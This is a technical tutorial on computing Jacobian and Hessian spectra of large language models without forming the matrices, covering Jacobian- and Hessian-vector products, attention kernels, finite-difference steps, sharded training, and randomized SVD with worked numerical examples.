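# Computing Jacobian and curvature spectra of large neural networks without forming the matrices

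## Which matrices are meant, and why they cannot be written out

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. Two kinds of matrix describe how the network responds to small changes. A Jacobian contains first derivatives, which measure how much each internal value changes when an earlier one changes. A Hessian contains second derivatives, which measure how the slope of the loss along one weight changes as another weight changes. The spectrum of either matrix is its list of singular values or eigenvalues, which measure how strong the response is in different directions.

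Hessian spectra are useful for monitoring training runs for instability, designing optimizers and searching for harmful or mislabeled training data, according to *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026). Jacobians mainly interest interpretability researchers, who study what a model represents internally. At the size of modern language models, most of these matrices are too large to store or too slow to compute. Matrix-free methods avoid this problem by using a matrix only to multiply vectors. How much they save depends on the matrix, and those discussed here range from 17 million to 10¹⁸ entries.

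### The residual stream and the activation Jacobian

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, a transformer (the design of nearly all current language models) keeps a vector of d numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The width d is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and 4,096 in many models with seven or eight billion weights. At the first layer, this vector holds little more than the identity of the current token (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, which it uses to predict the next token. The value of the residual stream at a layer in between is called an activation.

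A small change to one coordinate of an activation passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream, at the same position and every later one, approximately in proportion to the change. The activation Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions, with the derivative of coordinate j of the final residual stream with respect to coordinate i of the activation in row j, column i. Multiplying the Jacobian by any small change in the activation gives, to first order, the resulting change in the final residual stream.

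The matrix depends on the text and the pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand texts to get a single d-by-d matrix per layer. Their readout, the Jacobian lens, uses this averaged Jacobian.

### Singular values, and the trained alternative

A two-by-two example shows what a spectrum adds to the matrix entries. Let d be 2, and let the Jacobian have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). A change of length 1 in the first coordinate produces an output change of (3, 4), and the same change in the second produces (0, 5). Both outputs have length 5, so the network is equally sensitive to the two coordinates. Its sensitivity still depends on direction, because a change of length 1 along (1, 1) produces an output change of length √45, about 6.7, while one along (1, −1) produces an output change of length √5, about 2.2. These are the largest and smallest output lengths that any change of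 length 1 can produce.

The numbers 6.7 and 2.2 are the singular values of this matrix. The two input diagonals, scaled to length 1, are its right singular vectors. The corresponding output directions, (1, 3) and (3, −1), also scaled to length 1, are its left singular vectors. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD), which consists of perpendicular input directions, perpendicular output directions, and a stretching factor for each pair.

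The leading right singular vectors are attractive for interpretability because they provide candidate directions without any training. They are the directions in which a change most affects the rest of the network. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, decompose the averaged Jacobian at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and find that the singular values fall off rapidly. They keep the leading 1,536 of the 2,304 directions as a "live" subspace and set the rest aside as "quiet", but warn that quiet directions may still carry meaning. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) translates singular vectors into tokens in models with 3 to 70 billion weights. Its modified Jacobian exactly reproduces the model's computation for a given input, and a few singular vectors are enough to approximate that computation.

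The usual way to find directions is to train a sparse autoencoder. This method assumes that an activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a dictionary of far more than d directions, which the autoencoder learns. An encoder computes one coefficient for each direction in the dictionary and sets all but a few to zero. A decoder then multiplies the remaining coefficients by their directions and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts until the sum is close to the original activation. Noroozi and colleagues also train dictionaries, using 16,384 or 32,768 directions for an activation of 2,304 numbers and letting between 40 and 640 of them be active at a token.

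The two kinds of direction are therefore hardly interchangeable. A d-by-d Jacobian has at most d singular vectors on each side, all perpendicular to one another, whereas a dictionary can contain many times more than d directions, at any angle. Singular vectors are also computed from the network's derivatives, while dictionary directions are learned from a collection of its activations. The advantage of the SVD is convenience. *ICA Lens* (2026), which finds directions from the statistics of activations, argues that the resources needed to train dictionaries make it hard to train a new one for every model, layer and sparsity setting, and that a compact set of directions can already show which layers deserve a closer look.

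### Curvature: Hessian, Gauss-Newton and Fisher

The Hessian of a network with P weights is a P × P matrix whose entry in row i, column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues and eigenvectors together describe it fully. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative when the matrix reverses the direction.

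Take the Hessian with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), so 3 is an eigenvalue, and it sends (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so −1 is the other. Both entries on the diagonal are positive, which means that the loss curves upward when either weight changes alone. Raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount, however, and the loss curves downward. That is what the negative eigenvalue records, and singular values would miss it, because for a symmetric matrix they are the eigenvalues without their signs. (For a matrix that is not symmetric the two lists can differ altogether: the Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has eigenvalues 3 and 5.)

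The Hessian splits into two parts, because the loss is a function of the network's outputs and these are a function of the weights. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, start from one dimension. If f(x) = g(h(x)), two uses of the chain rule give

f″ = h′ g″ h′ + g′ h″.

With many weights and many outputs the same step gives, for each training example,

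H = JᵀCJ + Σⱼ gⱼKⱼ,

and the full Hessian is the average over examples. J is here the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights, a different matrix from the activation Jacobian. C holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, gⱼ is the slope of the loss along output j, and Kⱼ is the Hessian of output j with respect to the weights. The average of JᵀCJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. It is what remains when a linear approximation takes the place of the network, since every Kⱼ is then zero. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, C has no negative eigenvalues, and so G has none either.

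Dangel and colleagues work this out for a standard test function, which can be read as a network with two weights, x₁ and x₂, two outputs, 1 − x₁ and x₂ − x₁², and the sum of their squares as the loss. At the point (0, 1), their formulas give two diagonal matrices. The Hessian has diagonal entries −2 and 2, and the Gauss-Newton matrix G has 2 and 2. The loss curves downward along x₁ there, but G gives it upward curvature. At the minimum, (1, 1), both outputs are zero, so every gⱼ is zero and the two matrices agree.

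The agreement does not require perfect prediction. Kⱼ does not depend on which token actually came next, so the remainder also averages to zero over enough text if the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. A well-trained language model is closer to matching those frequencies than to predicting every token perfectly. An experiment on an actual model also supports the agreement, though it tests the whole linear approximation rather than the remainder alone. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 150 million weights, not counting its embedding matrices, and at ten checkpoints replaced the loss with a quadratic whose curvature was G. From the checkpoint halfway through training, the quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10 percent for less than 2 percent of the training run. From the checkpoint at 90 percent,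 it did so for 8 to 10 percent of the run, and 10 percent was the longest stretch they tested.

The Fisher matrix F instead describes how quickly the model's predictions change as its weights change. To build it, one draws a label from the model's own predicted distribution, computes the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights, multiplies the gradient by its own transpose, and averages over inputs and drawn labels. For a small weight change δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates the difference between the old and new predictions, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old to the new.

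The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices coincide for squared error and for softmax cross-entropy, the loss of language models. More generally, they coincide when the loss is the negative log-probability of an exponential-family distribution whose natural parameters are the network's outputs. Martens (2014) sets out this condition in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) restates it with a short proof. Under this condition, the log-probability is linear in the outputs, apart from a normalizing term that does not involve the label, so C is the same for every label and averaging over drawn labels does not change it. For a language model, meeting the condition means counting the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, as part of the loss and not of the network.

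If a vocabulary has two tokens with predicted probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the upper left entry of C is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The squared slope of the loss along the first score is 0.01 if the likely token is the label and 0.81 if the unlikely one is. Weighting these by the model's probabilities gives the same value, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The empirical Fisher matrix, a common shortcut, uses only the label in the data, so its entry there would be 0.01 or 0.81. Martens complains that people often call this matrix the Fisher or even the Gauss-Newton matrix, although in general it equals neither.

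*Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of methods that trace predictions back to training examples, gives two reasons for replacing the Hessian with G: the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, and it is intractable. The replacement alone solves only the first problem, because G is also P × P.

### Three sizes

"Infeasible" covers quite different situations. The calculations that show this assume a width of 4,096, a text of 1,000 tokens, a billion weights and 32-bit (four-byte) numbers.

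| Matrix | Rows and columns | Entries | Storage | Work to fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Jacobian, one pair of positions | d = 4,096 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 67 megabytes | 4,096 backward passes |
| Activation Jacobian, whole text | Td = 4.1 million | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 67 terabytes | 4.1 million backward passes |
| Hessian | P = 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 4 exabytes | 10⁹ Hessian-vector products |

A Jacobian between two positions fits on any laptop, but computing it can take a long time. A backward pass, the computation that produces gradients in training, starts from one output number and returns its derivatives with respect to everything earlier, which form one row of the matrix. The full matrix takes d passes, which is manageable for one text. An ordinary SVD routine then needs on the order of d³ operations, about 7 × 10¹⁰, which is little for current hardware. Averaging the matrix over a thousand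 texts takes four million passes. Noroozi and colleagues computed such an average over 1,000 prompts of at most 64 tokens, for a model of width 2,304.

Storage also becomes a problem when the matrix covers all positions of a text. Nearly half of its entries are zero because later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, but the rest take up 34 terabytes for one text and one pair of layers.

The Hessian would take too long to compute and too much space to store. Granziol and Juarev timed one Hessian-vector product, which yields one column if the vector picks out a single weight, at 2.16 seconds on eight graphics processors, for a model of 0.6 billion weights and a batch of 160 sequences. At that rate, computing all 600 million columns would take about 41 years, and the result would fill 1.4 exabytes. Even a network with a million weights has a Hessian that fills 4 terabytes, which is consistent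 with the observation by Meterez and colleagues that exact Hessian eigenvalues stop being practical when weights number in the millions. Considering one layer at a time does not help much, because the Hessian block for a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and fills 1.1 petabytes.

The Hessian's full set of eigenvectors would be too large to store even if it could be computed. For a model with a billion weights, one eigenvector takes 4 gigabytes, and the full set takes as much space as the Hessian itself. Any method that works at this scale must therefore be limited to a few leading eigenvectors, the distribution of the eigenvalues without their directions, or a simplified matrix described by fewer numbers.

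## Multiplying by a Jacobian or Hessian without forming it

Matrix-free methods only need to multiply vectors by matrices of derivatives, and the software used to train neural networks already has routines for this. These routines use automatic differentiation, which treats a network as a sequence of simple steps and applies the chain rule to one step at a time. Forward mode works from the input to the output and computes a Jacobian-vector product (JVP). Reverse mode works from the output back to the input and computes a vector-Jacobian product (VJP).

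### Forward and reverse mode on a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden values and two outputs. Its first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, then squares both. Its second layer computes y₁ = h₁² + h₂² and y₂ = h₁² − h₂². For the input (1, 1), h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so y₁ = 5 and y₂ = 3.

Forward mode starts with a direction of change in the input, say v = (1, 2). Since h₁ is the sum of the inputs, it changes at rate 1 + 2 = 3, while h₂ changes at rate 2. The square of a number h changes 2h times as fast as h, so the first square changes at rate 4 × 3 = 12 and the second at rate 2 × 2 = 4. The outputs therefore change at rates 12 + 4 = 16 and 12 − 4 = 8, and the JVP is (16, 8).

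Reverse mode starts with a weight for each output, say u = (2, 1), and finds the gradient of the weighted sum 2y₁ + y₂. The derivative of this sum is 2 + 1 = 3 with respect to h₁² and 2 − 1 = 1 with respect to h₂². Multiplying by 2h₁ = 4 and 2h₂ = 2 gives derivatives of 12 with respect to h₁ and 2 with respect to h₂. The input x₁ affects only h₁, but x₂ affects both hidden values, so the VJP is (12, 12 + 2) = (12, 14).

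The Jacobian here has rows (4, 6) and (4, 2), which confirms both results, but neither calculation used it. Programmers can also test their routines on large networks without knowing the Jacobian, because u·(Jv) and (uJ)·v must be equal. In the example, both are 40.

Forward mode can discard a layer's values as soon as the next layer has been computed. Reverse mode needs the hidden values 2 and 1 in the backward pass, so the software has to keep every layer's values, or keep some and recompute the rest.

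Two reverse passes can also produce a JVP. With u left as a variable, the VJP in the example is (4u₁ + 4u₂, 6u₁ + 2u₂). Its dot product with v = (1, 2) is 16u₁ + 8u₂, whose gradient with respect to u is the JVP, (16, 8). This method helps when the software has no forward-mode rule for some operation, but it only works if the software can differentiate its own backward pass.

### Hessian and Gauss-Newton products

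The gradient of the loss is a function of the weights, and the Jacobian of that function is the Hessian. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) is therefore a JVP of the gradient. With θ for the vector of all weights and L for the loss,

Hv = d/dε ∇L(θ + εv), taken at ε = 0, = ∇(∇L(θ)·v).

Barak Pearlmutter published this method in 1994 in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*. To evaluate the first expression, the software runs forward mode through the whole gradient calculation. For the second, it computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and runs reverse mode on the resulting number, a procedure called double backward. Both give the exact product, apart from rounding.

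Dangel and colleagues use the test function L = (1 − x₁)² + (x₂ − x₁²)². With v = (1, 0), the dot product ∇L·v is the first component of the gradient, −2(1 − x₁) − 4x₁(x₂ − x₁²). The gradient of this dot product is (2 − 4x₂ + 12x₁², −4x₁), which at the point (0, 1) equals (−2, 0), the first column of the Hessian there.

To multiply a vector by the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀCJ, we apply a JVP with respect to the weights, then multiply by C, then apply a VJP. At the same point, J sends (1, 0) to (−1, 0), C doubles this to (−2, 0), and the VJP returns (2, 0), the first column of the Gauss-Newton matrix. In a language model, C has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, but we don't have to form it either. If p contains the predicted probabilities, we can compute Cz by subtracting the p-weighted average of z from every entry of z, then multiplying each entry by its probability.

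Counting matrix multiplications gives a rough estimate of the compute each product needs. A linear layer needs one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one to send the gradient to the previous layer and one to get the gradient of the weights. A loss gradient therefore takes as much compute as three forward passes. An exact HVP differentiates all three multiplications, and the product rule adds two more for each, for a total of nine. Activation Jacobians need fewer because the weights are constant.

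| Product | Cost in forward passes | Stored values |
|---|---|---|
| JVP, activations | 2 | Current layer |
| VJP, activations | 2 | All layers |
| Loss gradient, for comparison | 3 | All layers |
| Gauss-Newton product | 5 | All layers |
| HVP, exact | 9 | All layers, about twice over |
| HVP, central difference | 6 | All layers |

*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) also describes the exact HVP as doubling memory use, and presents software for computing Hessian spectra on several processors. Every product with the Hessian or Gauss-Newton matrix also needs memory for the input and output vectors, each with as many entries as the model has weights.

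Actual running times can be longer than these counts suggest. In *JIVE*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use an image generator's Jacobian to make its images more varied, and they timed the products on FLUX.1-schnell. A forward pass took 0.31 seconds. An exact JVP took 1.73 seconds, 5.6 times as long, although it needed only three times the arithmetic. An exact JVP followed by a VJP took 2.43 seconds and raised peak memory from 22 to 35 gigabytes. Recomputing layer values instead of storing them cut peak memory to 24 gigabytes but raised the time to 2.79 seconds.

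### Attention kernels that lack the derivatives

The main practical obstacle is attention, the operation that moves information between token positions in a transformer. For a text of N tokens, each attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run in parallel) computes an N-by-N matrix of scores. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation, avoids storing this matrix. It computes the scores in small tiles in the fast memory of the graphics processor (GPU) and keeps only the output and one number per row, which it can use to recompute any tile later.

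FlashAttention is a fused kernel, a single GPU program that performs several steps at once. Automatic differentiation can't differentiate through the steps inside a fused kernel, so a programmer has to supply each derivative by hand. The standard kernels include only the first backward pass, which is all that training needs. A user of PyTorch, the most common training software, tried to compute the Hessian of a GPT model and got an error because the FlashAttention backward pass has no derivative (*RuntimeError*, an undated question on the PyTorch forum). *2nd derivative for attn is not working* reports the same error with another fused kernel in PyTorch 2.1, in code that had worked in version 1.13.

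Kernels like FlashAttention still typically lacked second derivatives in February 2026, according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026). *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) confirmed the gap for FlashAttention in September. Forward mode was also missing in October, when a benchmark in *Channel Match* (2026) listed FlashAttention as a forward pass without a JVP.

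The simplest remedy is to switch the fused kernel off, but this uses more memory. Granziol does this in HessFormer, and *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) does it for its sharpness measurements. Givans and colleagues tested a single attention layer the size of one in GPT-2 Small, with 12 heads and four texts at a time, and ordinary double backward ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU at 8,192 tokens. At that length, one set of score matrices has 3.2 billion entries and takes up 13 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, so six sets nearly fill the GPU.

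Several groups have written the missing kernels instead. Call the queries, keys and values of one attention head Q, K and V, each with a row per token, and let m be the length of a row. The scores are S = QKᵀ/√m, a softmax over each row turns them into probabilities P, and the output is O = PV. With a dot for the rate of change along the chosen direction, *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives the JVP as

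Ṡ = (Q̇Kᵀ + QK̇ᵀ)/√m,

Ȯ = PV̇ + (P ⊙ Ṡ)V − a ⊙ O,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and aᵢ is the average of row i of Ṡ under the probabilities in row i of P. The last term appears because the probabilities in each row must continue to add up to 1. A kernel can compute all of this tile by tile from what FlashAttention has already saved. The formulas contain four large matrix products, on top of the two in the forward pass, which explains why *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) puts the cost of an attention JVP at about three forward passes.

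In the *Channel Match* benchmark, which used 15,000 tokens, an ordinary PyTorch JVP took 454 milliseconds and 68 gigabytes of memory, while the fused kernel took 42 milliseconds and about 0.2 gigabytes. FlashAttention's forward pass alone took 4.8 milliseconds, so the fused JVP still took almost nine times as long as the operation it differentiates. All three works present JVP kernels for training or tuning generative models, but the kernels would work equally well for measuring a Jacobian.

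Double backward is harder to fuse, because some of its results are sums along the rows of the score matrix and others along the columns. Givans and colleagues use one pass for each kind of sum, and carry only two numbers per row from the first pass to the second. In their own measurements, the kernel handled 262,144 tokens on the single-layer test, while GradMem, an earlier set of kernels, had failed by 16,384 tokens. They also measured it in ten complete models, where it was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the best exact alternative that fit in memory, and allowed texts two to eight times as long.

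Their kernel also computes JVPs, though they present it as a tool for second derivatives. One of its four outputs is the derivative with respect to the gradient that enters the backward pass, and the formula for this output matches the one above for Ȯ term by term. This is the same trick we used with the variable u in the small network, applied to attention.

Curvature can also be measured without computing a Hessian-vector product. Kalra and colleagues take the optimizer's next update and search for the smallest step size along it that raises the loss. Their measure of curvature is two divided by that step size. The method takes five or six forward passes and no derivatives beyond the update itself, and they used it on models with up to 7 billion weights. However, it yields only one number for one direction, while methods that recover a spectrum need the whole vector Hv. Under plain gradient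 descent on a quadratic loss, that number can't exceed the largest Hessian eigenvalue and may be well below it.

### Finite differences and the choice of step

Finite differences give that vector, approximately, from first derivatives alone. Granziol and Juarev compute the gradient at two nearby settings of the weights and use

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / (2ε),

where v has length 1 and ε is a small step. Each gradient is an ordinary training gradient, so FlashAttention can stay on.

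The step has to be neither too large nor too small. In the Taylor expansion of the two gradients, the terms with even powers of ε cancel in the subtraction. What remains after the division is Hv plus a truncation error of (ε²/6)∇(D³L), where D³L is the third derivative of the loss along v. Rounding adds a second error. A computer stores each gradient to a relative precision ε_mach, and when it subtracts two nearly equal gradients, an error of about ε_mach‖∇L‖ survives. Dividing by ε magnifies it. The total is smallest near

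ε* = (ε_mach ‖∇L‖ / ‖∇(D³L)‖)^(1/3).

On the test function at (0, 1), the formula with v = (1, 0) gives −2 + 4ε² for the entry whose true value is −2, so the truncation error is 4ε². In 32-bit arithmetic (float32), ε_mach is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the gradient has length 2.8, so the rounding error is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷/ε. Reducing the step from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the truncation error from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ but raises the rounding error from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The total error is smallest with a step near 0.003.

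For large models, Granziol and Juarev recommend a step between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² in float32 and expect an error of order 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, they recommend a step of about 10⁻¹ and expect an error of order 10⁻². Both recommendations correspond to setting the ratio of the two norms in the formula to about 1.

An error of 10⁻² may be large compared with the product Hv. When the same authors tested whether the Hessian is block-diagonal, the part of Hv belonging to one transformer layer had a length of about 0.09 in a model with 0.6 billion weights and about 0.004 in one with 1.3 billion. These lengths follow from the absolute and relative errors they report.

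The reported measurements also disagree with the recommended step. On Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, the Hessian spectrum showed clear isolated eigenvalues for steps from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵, and at 10⁻², which the recommendation allows, it looked like the spectrum of a random matrix. The recommended range therefore overlaps the range that worked only at 10⁻³. A model with 1.4 billion weights gave consistent spectra for steps from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

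Part of the gap may come from the assumed ratio. For the best float32 step to fall between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, ‖∇(D³L)‖ must be between 120 and 120,000 times ‖∇L‖. That is plausible for a trained model, since training makes the gradient small. But a smaller step also increases rounding error. At 10⁻⁴ the rounding term is 1.2 × 10⁻³ times ‖∇L‖, so an error of 10⁻⁵ would require ‖∇L‖ to be below about 0.01.

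The formula also leaves out the rounding of the weights. If v is spread evenly over 160 million weights, each of its entries has size 8 × 10⁻⁵, and a step of 10⁻⁵ changes each weight by 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighboring float32 numbers near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart. The change is less than half that gap, so the sum rounds back to the original weight. This could explain why the computed spectrum was so inaccurate at a step of 10⁻⁵.

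This problem grows with the model, because the entries of a vector of length 1 get smaller as their number increases. Granziol and Juarev also used a step of 10⁻⁴ for a model with 120 billion weights. An evenly spread vector would then change each weight by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and in float32 only weights smaller than about 0.008 would change. In bfloat16 the gaps between numbers are 65,536 times as wide, and even the recommended step of 10⁻¹ would leave a weight of 0.02 unchanged in the 160-million-weight model. The problem is smaller for a vector concentrated on fewer weights, but the random vectors that start a spectral calculation are spread out. Counting the weights that change is easy and would be a sensible precaution.

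Granziol and Juarev nevertheless describe their products as exact, including in a table that contrasts their method with Kronecker approximations. The word is fair in that the method drops no part of the Hessian and assumes no structure. In automatic differentiation, however, "exact" normally means that there is no truncation error, and Zhang and colleagues use it in that sense to separate their two kinds of JVP.

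Dividing the difference between the gradients at θ + εv and θ − εv by 2ε gives the average of H(θ + tv)v for t between −ε and ε. This is the product of v with a Hessian smoothed along a line that depends on v. Lanczos iteration requires all products to come from the same matrix, and these don't quite, because the smoothing changes with each vector. Granziol and Juarev judged their step sizes by whether isolated eigenvalues appeared in the spectrum. Comparing the products with those from double backward, on a model small enough for both, would test their accuracy directly.

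The same shortcut works for activation Jacobians, but only for JVPs. Zhang and colleagues approximate the JVP by dividing the change in the output by the size of the change in the input. This took 0.62 seconds, compared with 1.73 for the exact version, and produced pictures with a similar balance of variety and quality. Their step had length 4, which is not very small given that a typical input in that space has length 256. They used reverse mode for VJPs, which this method can't compute without a separate forward pass for every coordinate.

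### Weights spread over many processors

A model with tens of billions of weights does not fit on one GPU during training. Fully sharded data parallelism gives each GPU a slice of the weights and a share of the text. The GPUs assemble the full weights of a layer just before using them and discard them afterward. In the backward pass they add up their gradients, and each keeps the part for its own slice.

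Granziol explains that double backward fails in this arrangement because the software sums the gradients outside the record that automatic differentiation keeps. This breaks the path that a second backward pass would follow. He notes that some compilers could in principle preserve the path, but no public PyTorch software offered this in 2025.

Finite differences need only ordinary gradient passes. Each GPU adds ε times its slice of v to its slice of the weights, and all the GPUs run a gradient pass. Each GPU then subtracts 2ε times its slice of v, and they run a second pass on the same text and restore the weights. The first gradient minus the second, divided by 2ε, approximates Hv, and each GPU already holds its slice of the result. Beyond the communication in the two gradient passes, the GPUs exchange at most one number, and the additions take little time.

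Granziol and Juarev measured how this scales with the number of GPUs. For the model with 0.6 billion weights, the product took 12.4 seconds on one GPU and 2.16 seconds on eight, a speedup of 5.7 times, or 72 percent of the ideal. For a model with 32 billion weights, going from one eight-GPU machine to two reduced the time from 9.4 to 5.2 seconds, even though the batch grew from 64 to 72 sequences.

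They also compared their method with HessFormer on eight GPUs, again with a 32-billion-weight model. Their product took 22 seconds for a batch of 80 sequences, and HessFormer's took 90 seconds for a batch of 32. They call this a fourfold speedup, but per sequence it is tenfold (0.28 seconds against 2.8) if the sequences were equally long. The conditions are not entirely clear, since 22 seconds for 80 sequences is much slower than the 9.4 seconds for 64 in their scaling test.

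Finite differences may account for little of that advantage. HessFormer uses exact double backward, and it places different layers on different GPUs to keep the computation graph intact. Only one of the eight GPUs works at a time, which could by itself explain most of a tenfold gap. HessFormer also runs without FlashAttention. Measured in multiplications, an exact HVP takes only 1.5 times the work of a central difference.

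## Finding the leading singular directions by random sampling

A few dozen products of the Jacobian J with random vectors often suffice to find the directions in which a network responds most strongly. A random vector has a component along every right singular vector of J, and multiplying by J scales each component by its singular value. Components with large singular values therefore make up a larger share of the result than they did of the random vector. The methods in this section all use this effect, but they differ in how many random vectors (probes) they start from, how many times they multiply them, and which intermediate results they keep.

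### Power iteration

Power iteration starts from a single probe v. Each round computes Jv with a JVP, then JᵀJv with a VJP, and rescales the result to length 1. Multiplying by JᵀJ scales the part of v along the i-th right singular vector by σᵢ², the square of its singular value, so v gradually turns toward the first right singular vector. The length of Jv is the estimate of σ₁.

The earlier Jacobian, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has singular values 6.71 and 2.24. The probe (1, 0) contains equal parts of the two right singular directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its JVP is (3, 4), and applying the VJP to that gives (25, 20), which contains nine times as much of (1, 1) as of (1, −1). After a second round, the ratio is 81 to 1. The estimate of σ₁ rises from 5 to 6.67 after one round and 6.71 after two.

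After one round, the estimate is only 0.5 percent too low, although the vector is still 6 degrees away from (1, 1). This is typical because the error in the singular value shrinks with the square of the angle.

The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the first two singular values. Here the ratio is 6.71/2.24, or about 3, so each round increases the component along the first singular direction by a factor of about 9 relative to the component along the second. If σ₂ were 98 percent of σ₁, the relative increase would be only about 4 percent per round.

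Finding the leading singular vectors requires both the JVP and the VJP. If J is square, repeatedly multiplying by J alone finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue instead. In the example, that eigenvector is (0, 1), which J stretches by a factor of 5. The leading right singular vector is 45 degrees away, and J stretches it by 6.71. Zhang and colleagues offer multiplying by J alone as an option that takes less computation for image generators. In 500 samples per model, they found that the leading eigenvector and singular vectors agreed closely in generators that work in many steps, but less well in generators distilled to work in a few.

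### Blocks of vectors and randomized SVD

Block power iteration, or subspace iteration, finds k directions by starting from k probes and multiplying all of them in each round. The probes would all turn toward the first singular vector if left alone, so the software makes them orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1) after each multiplication.

Randomized SVD uses the same multiplications but stops after very few. It makes up for this by starting from more probes than the number of directions wanted, and by finishing with an exact SVD of a much smaller matrix. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding Structure with Randomness*, turned it into a standard procedure:

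1. Draw k + p probes with independent, normally distributed entries and make them the columns of a matrix Ω. The p extra probes are a safety margin, and 5 or 10 are usually enough.
2. Compute Y = JΩ, which takes k + p JVPs.
3. If the singular values fall off slowly, add power steps. In each one, orthonormalize the columns of Y, multiply them by Jᵀ (k + p VJPs), orthonormalize again, and multiply by J (k + p JVPs). One or two power steps usually suffice.
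4. Orthonormalize the columns of Y to get a matrix Q.
5. Compute B = QᵀJ, which takes k + p VJPs, one for each column of Q.
6. Compute an ordinary SVD of B, which has only k + p rows. Its singular values and right singular vectors are the estimates for J.
7. Multiply the left singular vectors of B by Q to get estimates of the left singular vectors of J, and keep the leading k.

With q power steps, the method takes 2(q + 1)(k + p) products, half of them JVPs and half VJPs. A GPU can process k + p of these at a time as a batch, because the products within a batch are independent. Only the 2(q + 1) batches have to run in sequence.

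With the single probe (1, 0) and no power steps, the small Jacobian gives Y = (3, 4) and Q = (0.6, 0.8). The VJP of Q is B = (5, 4), whose length, 6.40, is the estimate of σ₁. The difference J − QB has rows (0, −2.4) and (0, 1.8), and its largest singular value, 3, is the approximation error. The best rank-one approximation would have an error of 2.24, the second singular value of J.

Step 3 orthonormalizes between products so that rounding error doesn't erase the weaker directions. Without it, two power steps would multiply the component along each singular direction by the fifth power of its singular value. In float32, any direction with a singular value below about 4 percent of the largest would then be lost to rounding error. In bfloat16, the threshold would be about 38 percent.

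### How large the error can be

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The best approximation of rank k keeps the k leading triplets (each a singular value with its left and right vectors), and its error is σₖ₊₁, the first singular value it drops. Randomized SVD comes close to this if the other dropped values are small. The published version, Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2011), bounds the expected error without power steps by

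E‖J − QQᵀJ‖ ≤ (1 + √(k/(p−1))) σₖ₊₁ + (e√(k+p)/p) (Σⱼ﹥ₖ σⱼ²)^(1/2).

On the left, ‖·‖ is the largest singular value, so the norm gives the largest output error for any input change of length 1. E averages this error over random draws of the probes. The first term on the right is the best possible error at rank k times a factor that shrinks toward 1 as p grows. The second term arises because every probe also picks up the directions outside the leading k, and it includes the sum of the squares of all their singular values. Here e is about 2.718, and p must be at least 2.

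Taking q power steps raises each singular value in the bound to the power 2q + 1, and the whole right-hand side to the power 1/(2q + 1). Small singular values then contribute almost nothing to the sum.

Suppose a 4,096-by-4,096 Jacobian has singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and we want the first 10 directions using 10 extra probes. The smallest possible error at rank 10 is 1/11, or 0.091, so the first term of the bound is 2.05 × 0.091 = 0.19. The squares of the remaining 4,086 singular values sum to 0.095. The square root of that sum is 0.31, so the second term is 1.22 × 0.31 = 0.37.

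| Power steps | Products | Bound on expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.12 |

Computing the full matrix would take 4,096 products, 34 times as many as the 120 in the last row. For the same number of products, power steps also lower the bound more here than extra probes do, since 60 probes without power steps would take 120 products but lower the bound only to 0.26. The bounds hardly depend on the size of the matrix, and would stay the same to two digits if the singular values continued in the same way for all 4.1 million dimensions of a 1,000-token text.

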